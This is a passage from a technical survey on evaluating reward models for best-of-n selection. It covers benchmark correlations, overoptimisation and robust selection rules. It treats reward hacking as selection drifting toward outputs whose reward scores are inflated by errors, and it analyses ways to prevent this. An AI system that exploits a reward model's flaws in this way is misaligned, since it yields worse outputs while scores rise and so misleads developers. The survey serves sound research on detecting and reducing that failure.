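Results were more encouraging for CARB, a cultural-awareness benchmark that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built for *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Its prompts cover ten cultures, and each has one appropriate response and three that other language models wrote from mismatched cultural information. The researchers used 20 reward models for best-of-16 selection with several generators and measured the results on three tests. GPT-4o judged two of them, and the third had answers that could be marked right or wrong. CARB scores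 had strong positive rank correlations with the results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, had weak ones.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive correlation between scores on a benchmark of cognitive behavioural therapy dialogue and the results of selection. The preferred response always comes from an existing counselling case, and the rejected ones come from language models told to make subtle mistakes, such as not listening to the client. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs, and their majority choice matched the intended answer in 96% of them.

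| Benchmark | Reward models | Generator | n | Judge | Link with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 16 | Standard test scoring | Pearson 0.87 |
| CheemsBench | 26 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 32 | People | Stronger than RewardBench and RMB |
| CheemsBench | 26 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 32 | GPT-4o | Stronger than RewardBench and RMB |
| CARB | 20 | Several | 16 | GPT-4o and correct answers | Strong, positive |
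| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 16 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Spearman 0.26 |

In every case, the researchers who built the benchmark also chose the selection test, usually one on the same subject. This may explain part of the new benchmarks' advantage over older ones, but it also suggests developers should prefer a benchmark close to their own use.

### Equal accuracy, different selections

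Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can select very differently, depending on where in the ranking they make their errors. Suppose six clips for one prompt have true ratings of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and two reward models each make a single mistake:

- **Model A** puts the 3.0 clip first and orders the rest correctly.
- **Model B** puts the 2.0 clip third, just above the 3.5 clip, and orders the rest correctly.

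Each model gets 12 of the 15 pairs right, which is an accuracy of 80%. Their Spearman correlations with the true ratings are also the same, at 0.66. Now draw n of the six clips at random and let each model choose. The table gives the average true rating of the chosen clip over all possible draws:

| n | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 3.83 |
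| 3 | 3.63 | 3.93 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 3.47 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

With two candidates, the models are equally good, because best-of-2 is a pairwise comparison. With six, model B always returns the best clip, while model A returns one that is worse than a random choice. As n grows, model B's mistake matters less because a better clip is nearly always available, while model A's matters more because the overrated clip is more likely to be among the candidates.

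A test in the style of RewardBench 2, where each model has to identify the best of four clips, would show the difference between models A and B. Model A would succeed in 5 of the 15 possible sets and model B in 14. But four candidates may be too few to reveal rare errors. If a reward model overrates one clip in a hundred, few sets of four will contain such a clip, but about 27% of sets of 32 will.

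### Easy pairs and unfamiliar candidates

In many benchmarks, the worse response is deliberately flawed, which can make it too easy to spot. Malik and colleagues used both natural errors and errors they had instructed a model to make in their factuality prompts. Reward models were less accurate on the natural errors. Best-of-n candidates contain only natural errors, so accuracy on artificial ones tends to overstate how well a reward model will select.

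The benchmark's responses may also be far better or worse than the generator's. In the Personalized RewardBench study, the judge gave even the rejected answers an average of 0.39, while the best selected answers from the small generator scored 0.23, apparently on the same scale. The benchmark therefore tests distinctions between fluent answers from a much stronger model, but selection required finding the best of a weak model's poor answers.

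Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and found that reward models rank text from their own base model, or from closely related models, somewhat higher than other reward models do. Like the generator-wide errors of music reward models, this bias can change the score on a benchmark that compares different generators, but it largely cancels out in best-of-n, where all candidates come from the same generator.

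PRMB is particularly prone to this kind of error. Its preferred responses come from counselling cases and its rejected ones from language models, so a reward model could score well just by recognising machine-written text. Zhou and colleagues removed responses of unusual length, but other differences in style may remain.

Mixing generators does not always matter, though. For their factuality prompts, Malik and colleagues tested sets of four responses from a single model against sets from several models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. For the precise-instruction prompts they always used a single model, because otherwise a good response that broke the instruction might be paired with a poor one that followed it.

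### Pooled prompts

Some benchmarks calculate a single correlation over outputs for many different prompts, which can be completely misleading about how well a reward model selects outputs.

Suppose a generator handles some prompts better than others, so that average quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, while the quality of clips for the same prompt varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reward model that scores every clip at the average quality for its prompt would have a correlation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89, with quality over all clips. It would still be useless for best-of-n selection, because it gives all the clips for a prompt the same score.

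Another reward model measures the differences between clips for one prompt perfectly, but adds the same random constant to every score for that prompt, also with a standard deviation of 1. Its pooled correlation is only 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, yet it always selects the best clip. This second case is plausible because training on same-prompt comparisons leaves such a constant undetermined.

Per-prompt correlations avoid this problem, as do pairwise tests in which both outputs answer the same prompt.

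### A benchmark built for selection

A benchmark for best-of-n should use candidates from the generator that developers intend to use, with the same sampling settings, and have people rate every candidate. CheemsBench's selection test comes closest. Graded ratings would improve on its better-or-not marks because they would show whether a reward model picks the best candidate or just an acceptable one.

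The main result should be the quality of the chosen output, not the share of pairs in the right order. A useful measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reward model achieves:

(average quality of chosen outputs − average quality of all candidates) / (average quality of best candidates − average quality of all candidates)

Random selection scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1. In the example with six clips, model B scores 1 and model A scores −0.2. Developers would also need the numerator by itself, because 90% of a tiny possible improvement may not justify generating the extra samples. When ratings are noisy, one group of raters should identify the best candidate and another should rate it, since the first group's ratings of that candidate are probably too high.

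One set of m rated candidates is enough to calculate the expected rating from best-of-n selection for every n up to m. The candidate that the reward model ranks jth is selected in C(m − j, n − 1) of the C(m, n) possible draws of n candidates, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected rating is the average of the candidates' ratings, each weighted by the share of draws in which that candidate is selected. Calculating it for each n, as in the table above, would also show where increasing n starts to lower the rating, if it does.

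Such a benchmark would need many more than 87 prompts. If, on 30% of prompts, only one of two reward models picks a music clip that beats the baseline, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in their win rates would take over 900 prompts. With 32 ten-second clips per prompt, one listener would need about 80 hours to hear them all once, but the ratings could be reused to test every new reward model until the generator changes.

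## When a higher score stops meaning a better output

Overoptimisation means selecting or training so hard on a reward score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Researchers also call it reward hacking and consider it a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer who watches only the reward score will miss the problem, because the score rises with n even when quality does not.

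### Smaller gains, plateaus and declines

The winner's curse, which makes gains smaller than the scores suggest, is ordinary regression to the mean rather than overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that expected quality still rises with the score when quality and scoring error are independent and both normally distributed.

At a plateau, additional candidates stop improving the selected output. Suppose a reward model can separate the better half of a generator's outputs from the worse half, but cannot rank outputs within either half. Best-of-3 then improves quality by 0.60 standard deviations (SD) and best-of-10 by 0.80 SD, which is the average of the better half and the most that any larger n can achieve. A plateau can also occur with a perfect reward model, if the generator cannot produce anything better.

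In a true decline, a larger n gives worse outputs than a smaller one. Khalaf and colleagues use "hacking threshold" for the point where quality begins to fall, and they count only a decline as reward hacking. Generating too many candidates at a plateau only wastes computation, but past the threshold it also gives the user a worse output.

### A rare flaw that scores highest

A small group of bad outputs with very high scores is enough to cause a decline. Suppose that 99% of a generator's outputs are ordinary and that their scores have a correlation of 0.61 with quality, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. The other 1% share a flaw that always gives them the highest scores, but each is 3 SD worse than the average ordinary output.

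Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever there is at least one among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. In all other cases the normal model applies, so

expected quality = 0.99^n × 0.61 × (expected maximum of n standard normal values) − 3 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| n | Chance of returning a flawed output | Expected quality if no outputs had the flaw (SD) | Expected quality with the flaw (SD) | Win rate over one sample, with the flaw |
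|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.03 | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.52 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 32 | 28% | 1.27 | 0.09 | 61% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.54 | −1.34 | 33% |

Expected quality peaks at n = 8, and by n = 40 the selected output is worse on average than a single random sample. Quality declines because the benefit of choosing among ordinary outputs grows very slowly with n, while the chance of drawing a flawed output at first grows almost in proportion to n.

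The average also doesn't show how much results vary between requests. At n = 32, about 72% of requests get an output 1.27 SD better than average, and the remaining 28% get one 3 SD worse.

Pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal this flaw. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a flawed output, so even if the reward model gets nearly all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy falls from 71% to just under 70%. A test with 500 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, too wide to detect that drop.

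### Heavy-tailed errors

The flawed outputs in this example are worse than average, but quality can decline even when scoring errors are unrelated to it. Whether it does depends on how common very large errors are. An error 6 SD above the mean occurs about once in a billion draws from a normal distribution. In Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, an error that large occurs about once in a thousand draws.

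An output can get a very high score because it is extremely good or because the reward model badly overrates it. If quality and error are both normally distributed, very high scores usually reflect some of both. If quality is normally distributed but the error is heavy-tailed, the highest scores among many candidates come almost entirely from error, and the top-scoring one is no better than a random output.

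Suppose that in the rare-flaw example, the 1% of outputs that always score highest are of average quality instead of 3 SD worse. Expected quality rises to a peak of 0.94 SD above the generator's average at about n = 22, then falls to 0.56 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 500. It approaches the average but does not drop below it. Selection is worse than a random choice only if the overrated outputs are also worse than average.

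Errors also account for more of the top scores if truly outstanding outputs are rarer than in a normal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how a large reward model scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. For all four prompts, the distribution had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones.

Khalaf and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which found that a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation in training when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

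### Gao and colleagues' synthetic gold reward

Measuring a decline with human judges is expensive because it takes many judgements at many values of n. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judges, and called its score the gold reward. They took pairs of responses to written instructions and labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they used the smaller models to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and measured the gold reward of the selected responses.

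The gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the researchers found that it followed a simple curve:

gold reward gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly further selection cancels it out. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when tested up to n = 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

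According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline can be very slow. A gain that peaks at n = 10 disappears at about n = 740, and one that peaks at n = 100 disappears at about n = 5 million. The rare-flaw example declines far more abruptly, so a developer can't count on a gradual decline with every reward model.

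Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to selected responses becoming unlike the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then favour answers that are far too long.

Larger reward models did better. As the number of parameters increased, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with its logarithm, and β became smaller. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward.

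A larger generator did not make overoptimisation worse. Selection improved the responses of a 6-billion-parameter generator less than those of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's responses were better to begin with. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

The main weakness of this design is that the gold reward comes from a 6-billion-parameter model, not from human preference. The experiment treats that model's errors as correct, so it cannot detect flaws that the gold model shares with the smaller ones. Shared flaws are a real possibility because all the models were versions of GPT-3. The labels also lacked the random disagreement found in human votes. The experiment shows how overoptimisation works, but its values of α and β may not apply to a reward model trained on people's judgements.

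### How much preference data helps

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models to find the missing formula for training data. Their gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

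This peak grew approximately with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The results therefore support roughly logarithmic growth more clearly than the exact formula.

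The researchers also derived the formula from a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed. The expected improvement from any selection or training method is then at most

SD of true reward × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

where K is the KL divergence from the generator and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more selection can still help. Once the data term is smaller, raising n further cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better responses.

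In this model, the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Developers can't calculate that n from the formula, because nobody knows p for a real generator. The labels don't have to be perfect, though. When the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the peak still grew in much the same way.

### Falling accuracy on reasoning problems

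Problems with known correct answers can be used to test for overoptimisation without human judges or a gold reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generate up to 512 answers to each problem and used OASST, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, to select among them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BBH-Hard (varied, difficult reasoning tasks).

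| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy fell on all three tests. On GSM8K, about eight more problems in every hundred got a wrong answer than at the best n. On BBH-Hard, the reward model almost never selected a correct answer from 512 candidates, although it selected ten times as many correct answers at its best n.

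Like OASST, two newer reward models of comparable size from the Skywork series improved accuracy on GSM8K at first and then reduced it, and neither did as well as OASST. Yu and colleagues point out that reward models are known to give higher scores to certain formats and other surface features that have little to do with correctness. With more candidates, a wrong answer that has these features becomes more likely to get the highest score.

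In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K when they used OASST to select answers from several other generators. The decline therefore does not depend on one particular language model, though much of this evidence involves a single reward model. With stronger reward models, the decline may begin at a larger n, or not at all within the range that developers have the compute to run.

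### When quality can rise and fall

Whether a reward model causes a decline in true quality depends on how true quality changes from its lowest-scored outputs to its highest-scored ones. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs that score higher than a share u of the generator's outputs. As n grows, best-of-n picks outputs with u near 1 more often.

If q(u) rises to the top of the ranking, a larger n always helps. If it rises to some point and then falls, best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. Quality may improve before that, or fall from the start if the turning point comes early in the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, which they call reward grokking, where quality first falls with n and then rises.

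They also claim that, for any bounded true reward, the best-of-n curve can change direction at most once. This holds when q(u) itself changes direction at most once, but not in general. For example, if q(u) = 0.36u − 0.64u² + 0.33u³, expected quality rises until n = 2, falls until n = 12 and then rises again. A developer who sees quality fall between two values of n therefore cannot be certain that it will keep falling.

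Errors at the top of the ranking are enough to cause a decline. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made a reward model that agreed with the true reward except among the highest scores, where better responses got lower scores. Even when the reversal was limited to the top 5% of responses, a less aggressive selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. At n = 50, 92% of random candidate sets contain at least one response from the top 5%.

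The same researchers also tested small reward models trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Their setup was similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of these models also produced a rise and fall, without any deliberate reversal of the scores.

### Coverage and the limits of selection

A reward model can have a small average error and still fail on the outputs that matter most. Huang and colleagues ask how close any selection method can then come to an ideal one. Their answer depends on coverage, which is how readily the generator produces the outputs that the ideal method would return. If the generator produces output y with probability π(y), and the ideal method returns it with probability π*(y), the coverage coefficient is

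C = average of π*(y) / π(y), over outputs returned by the ideal method

A small C means good coverage. Suppose the ideal method returns a random output from the generator's best 1%. It is then 100 times as likely as the generator to return any given one of these outputs, so C is 100. The generator needs 100 samples on average to produce an output from this top 1%.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error as ε, the root mean squared difference between its score and the true reward over the generator's normal output. With rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.05 could mean an error of 0.05 on every output. It could also mean no error on 99% of outputs and an error of 0.5 on the best 1%, which would make those outputs very hard to find.

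They prove that no selection method can rule out this kind of failure. For any method, there is some combination of true reward and reward model for which the expected reward falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × ε × √C

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125. More computation cannot remove it, because the scores do not contain the information needed to do so.

Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough relative to C, its shortfall is at most a constant times

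C × log(1/ε) / n + ε × √n

The first term shrinks as n increases, because the candidates are more likely to include a good output. The second term grows because of reward errors. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it was under the generator, so the reward model's mean squared error on selected outputs can be up to n times as large as on outputs sampled directly from the generator.

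At the best n, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the limit for the best possible method is proportional to ε. Halving the reward model's error would halve that limit but cut the best-of-n shortfall by only 37%. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where best-of-n does this badly at every n, and cases where its shortfall grows with √n, so a more careful analysis could not remove the gap.

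Best-of-n nearly reaches the limit under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which caps the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) rather than its average. In the example with the best 1% of outputs, every ratio is 100, so the largest and the average are equal and best-of-n is close to optimal. For language models, the largest ratio can be far higher than the average, because an ideal method may strongly favour a few responses that the generator almost never produces.

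These lower bounds all describe worst cases. They show that a small average error does not guarantee good selection, but not how often the errors of real reward models fall where they harm selection most.

### Expected reward and win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by judging it on its win rate over a single sample from the generator. With a well-chosen n, they prove, no other method that only draws samples and scores them can guarantee a substantially better win rate. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions:

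| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true reward | High win rate |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error of its scores | Share of pairs it puts in the wrong order |
| Coverage | Average probability ratio | Share of the ideal method's output that stays out of reach when no output can become more than M times as likely |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall well short of the limit | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
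| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can decline | Can decline |

The main question is how much a rare but terrible output should count. One such output can lower the average reward by any amount the scale allows, but it can lose only one comparison. If the flawed outputs in the rare-flaw example were 10 SD worse than average instead of 3, the outputs selected at n = 10 would be no better on average than a random sample, yet best-of-10 would still win 69% of comparisons. According to Sriraman and Block, the worst cases in the earlier proofs rely on rare outputs with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

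They also object to measuring reward models by mean squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes that error completely but doesn't change the pairwise error or which outputs best-of-n chooses. However, Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward, so a developer who cares about the average cannot rely on their result.

The choice of measure makes no difference to the results on GSM8K. When every answer is either right or wrong,

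win rate = ½ + ½ × (accuracy of selected answers − accuracy of single samples)

so the two measures always rise and fall together. The drop from 79.3% to 71.5% in accuracy is also a drop of about 4 percentage points in win rate. Judging by win rate makes a well-chosen n look better, but it does not make a very large n safe.

The new guarantee is also weak for the reward models that exist for music. If e is the pairwise error, Sriraman and Block limit the shortfall in win rate caused by reward errors to a constant times

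n × e × log(1/e)

Even if the constant were only 1, a pairwise error of 10% would limit the shortfall in win rate to 1.15 at n = 5, which is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1. The guarantee is useful only when the pairwise error is far below 1/n. Music reward models disagree with listeners on roughly 25 to 30% of pairs, and their error is probably too large even without the noise in the votes. Best-of-n may still work well with such models, as the normal model suggests, but neither paper's theory guarantees it.

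Experiments partly support the more favourable view. Sriraman and Block note that, in tests by Huang and colleagues, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly either outperformed the more complicated, theoretically optimal method or matched it with fewer samples. That n is hard to find because it depends on the prompt, the generator and the reward model.

For music, the two measures should usually disagree less than in the extreme cases. Listeners rate clips on a limited scale, which limits how far below average a bad clip can score. On a scale from 1 to 5 with an average of 3.2 and an SD of 0.5, the worst possible clip is 4.4 SD below average. A listener can also easily skip a bad clip, so the win rate is a reasonable measure for casual listening. Average quality, or the share of clips below some minimum standard, is more relevant to a service that plays the selected clip to an audience without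 checking it first.

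## Selection rules that guard against reward errors

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the benefits of selection while avoiding the decline at large n. Most limit how much a very high score counts, and some lower the scores that look least reliable. Each has at least one setting the developer must choose. The experiments described below measured the results using correct answers or another reward model, never human judgments.

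### Choosing n with human ratings

The most direct protection is to keep ordinary best-of-n and choose n using human ratings. A developer could generate 32 candidates for each of 200 prompts, have people rate them all, and use the counting formula given earlier to calculate the expected rating for every n up to 32. The developer would then use the n with the highest expected rating for new prompts. If the candidates were ten-second clips, one listener would need about 18 hours to hear all 6,400 of them.

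In the rare-flaw example, 200 prompts would usually be enough to show that n = 32 is worse than n = 10. They would not be enough to distinguish n = 8 from n = 10, but the two differ in expected quality by only about 0.01 SD.

This method assumes that new prompts resemble the rated ones and that the generator and reward model stay the same. Using a single n is also a compromise, because the best n varies between prompts.

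Khalaf and colleagues automate the choice with a method called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs that have both a reward score and a true score. It converts each reward score into a percentile u, from 0 to 1, and then solves for the n at which a small increase no longer changes expected quality:

∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

Here q(u) is the average true quality at percentile u. At n = 10, the factor in brackets is positive above the 90th percentile and negative below it, so a slightly larger n makes outputs from the top 10% more likely and all others less likely. At the best n, this kind of shift no longer raises average true quality.

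The calculation is quick, but it finds any point where the curve is flat. That could be a minimum, or one of several turning points, so plotting the whole curve is safer. Khalaf and colleagues describe the need for true scores as a main limitation. They suggest getting these scores from a language model or a more expensive reward model, but HedgeTune then misses any error that this source shares with the original reward model.

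### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the automatic choice of the top candidate with a weighted lottery. The developer draws n candidates, scores them and returns candidate i with probability

e^(λ × score of i) / Σ e^(λ × score of j)

where the sum runs over all n candidates. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. (This is the convention of Khalaf and colleagues; in the original paper λ runs the other way.)

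For a fixed λ, as the number of candidates grows, the distribution of selected outputs approaches the one that reinforcement learning aims for with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/λ for moving away from the generator. Adding candidates therefore does not keep pushing selection towards the highest scores.

If scores are normally distributed with an SD of 1, the average selected score approaches λ SD above the mean as the number of candidates grows. With λ = 1, selecting from even thousands of candidates raises the average score only about as much as best-of-4 does.

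A few extreme scores can still dominate the random draw, because the weights grow exponentially with the score. Suppose the flawed outputs in the rare-flaw example score 4 SD above the mean. With λ = 1 and a very large n, soft best-of-n returns a flawed output 25% of the time, and expected quality is 0.3 SD below average. No other λ raises expected quality more than about 0.1 SD above average. Converting scores to percentiles first, as HedgeTune does, largely solves this problem. Expected quality with λ = 10 is then 0.54 SD above average at any large n, close to the 0.57 SD of best-of-10.

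Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters. AlpacaRM, a larger reward model trained on human preferences, supplied both the training labels and the true scores, and some runs had 25% label noise. With a tuned λ, soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline that followed it. When the reward model's scores always conflicted with AlpacaRM's, the best λ was zero, which is equivalent to no selection.

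The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting instead of two. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. If scores are percentiles, its output distribution is almost identical to the ideal distribution that soft best-of-n approaches. For the same average score, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher. Quality can still rise and fall as μ increases, so μ needs tuning just as n does.

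Yu and colleagues object that these methods improve little on ordinary best-of-n. They suggest that best-of-n already stays close to the generator in KL divergence unless n is enormous, so a KL penalty adds little protection.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues designed a rule that reaches their limit for any selection method, up to a constant factor. It gives each output a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

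weight = max( 0, (score − t) / β )

The developer chooses β, and a larger β means more caution. The rule has four steps:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which their average weight is 1.
3. Draw N more outputs and consider them in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra random sample if none passes.

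In their experiments, the researchers used the same samples for steps 1 and 3.

The linear rule never selects outputs that score below the threshold. Above it, an output's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas in soft best-of-n each extra point multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. The linear rule also saves computation. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it needs on the order of 10 samples, while rejection sampling with exponential weights could need on the order of e^10, or about 22,000.

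The linear weights come from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient of the selected outputs. The researchers chose this penalty because the average reward error on those outputs is at most about ε√C, so keeping C small limits how much reward errors can distort the selection.

Once N is large enough, the shortfall in expected reward is at most a constant times

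ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where C is now the coverage coefficient of the ideal method. The second term is the cost of too much caution, and the third is the cost of too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three equal. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, β is 0.005 and N is about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best n for ordinary best-of-n would be about 160 on the same basis. Unlike best-of-n, the new rule keeps its guarantee if the developer draws far more samples.

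The experimental results are less decisive. The researchers compared the two rules on answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 candidates per question. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both rules raised accuracy by similar amounts (12.1% and 13.1% for best-of-n, 12.0% and 12.4% for the pessimistic rule). The comparison gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but not n.

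They acknowledge that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They attribute this to best-of-n already being close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect the rule to have a clearer advantage when grading is finer. That would make the rule more relevant to music, but they have not tested it there. The rule also requires scores within a known range, which Bradley-Terry scores do not have.

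Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative because it penalises all departures from the generator's usual output equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Another objection is that the best β depends on C and ε, which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues concede this, but reply that best-of-n cannot reach the same guarantee even when both are known. Because β is separate from N, a developer can also tune the rule's caution once and then use as many samples as the budget allows.

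### Sampling from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block's rule is simpler. The developer draws N outputs, ranks them by score and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 100 and M = 10, the developer picks at random from the ten highest-scored outputs. If N is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

As N grows, the rule approaches random sampling from the top 1/M of the generator's possible outputs. Each output is then at most M times as likely as before, so the share of outputs with serious reward errors can grow at most M-fold. With M = 10 and a perfect reward model, the selected output beats a single sample 95% of the time. Rewind-and-repeat has the same win rate with a threshold that one output in ten reaches, but it requires the developer to know that threshold in advance.

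In the rare-flaw example, M = 10 gives an expected quality of about 0.69 SD at any large N, more than ordinary best-of-n achieves at any n.

Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

coverage gap at M + M × e + 1/N

where the coverage gap is the share of the ideal method's output that this M-fold cap puts out of reach, and e is the pairwise error. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks. If the comparison is with a different system instead of the generator itself, the guarantee is weaker, and the last term becomes √(M/N). For N = 100 and M = 10, that is 0.32 instead of 0.01.

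The researchers also prove that the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse on win rate, but they test neither rule experimentally. With a pairwise error of 25%, as in music, M × e reaches 1 at M = 4, so the guarantee does not cover stronger selection. The developer still has to tune M. The researchers expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n is not a concern, and they say their own rule may be too conservative in practice.

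### Reward-model ensembles

An earlier remedy is to train several reward models, with different random starting points or samples of the data, and combine their scores. The developer can take the average or something more cautious, such as the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the spread. The idea is that a strange output may get too high a score from one model but is less likely to get one from all of them.

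Averaging only removes the errors that differ between models. If k models share part of their error and each adds an independent error of its own, then

variance of average error = shared variance + individual variance / k

If each model agrees with true preferences on 71% of pairs and half of its error variance is shared, five models together would reach 75%, and an unlimited number only 76%. The spread between the models cannot reveal the remaining error either, because models that make the same mistake agree with each other.

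Shared errors are likely when the models are trained on the same labels. CMI-Pref annotators often chose before a clip had ended, so every model trained on their choices may fail to penalize a flaw near the end. Models built on the same encoder also share its errors. An ensemble of TuneJury models would take little compute to train, since only the small scoring network needs training, but all of them would receive the same unusual CLAP vectors for MusicGen-medium. Using different encoders would help with this error but not with errors caused by annotators choosing early.

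Yu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They also argue that most organisations cannot afford to train several large reward models.

### Caution

Yu and colleagues look for unreliable scores with a single reward model. Their method, called caution, lowers the score of any output that looks unfamiliar. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states that a trained network predicts badly.

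To set it up, the developer generates ordinary outputs for a collection of prompts and runs them through the early layers of the reward model, ten in the main experiments. A second, smaller network (the predictor) learns to reproduce the features that these layers compute. No human labels are necessary. The predictor does well on outputs similar to its training data and worse on unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

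adjusted score = reward score − w × (prediction error)²

The output with the highest adjusted score wins. The extra computation per candidate is similar to the cost of scoring it.

The researchers trained the predictor on at most 5,000 answers to GSM8K problems and then tested it on all three of their datasets. The table shows accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in brackets:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
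|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BBH-Hard. The researchers describe its accuracy on GSM8K as rising throughout, but in their figures, accuracy at n = 512 is 1.5 points below its peak.

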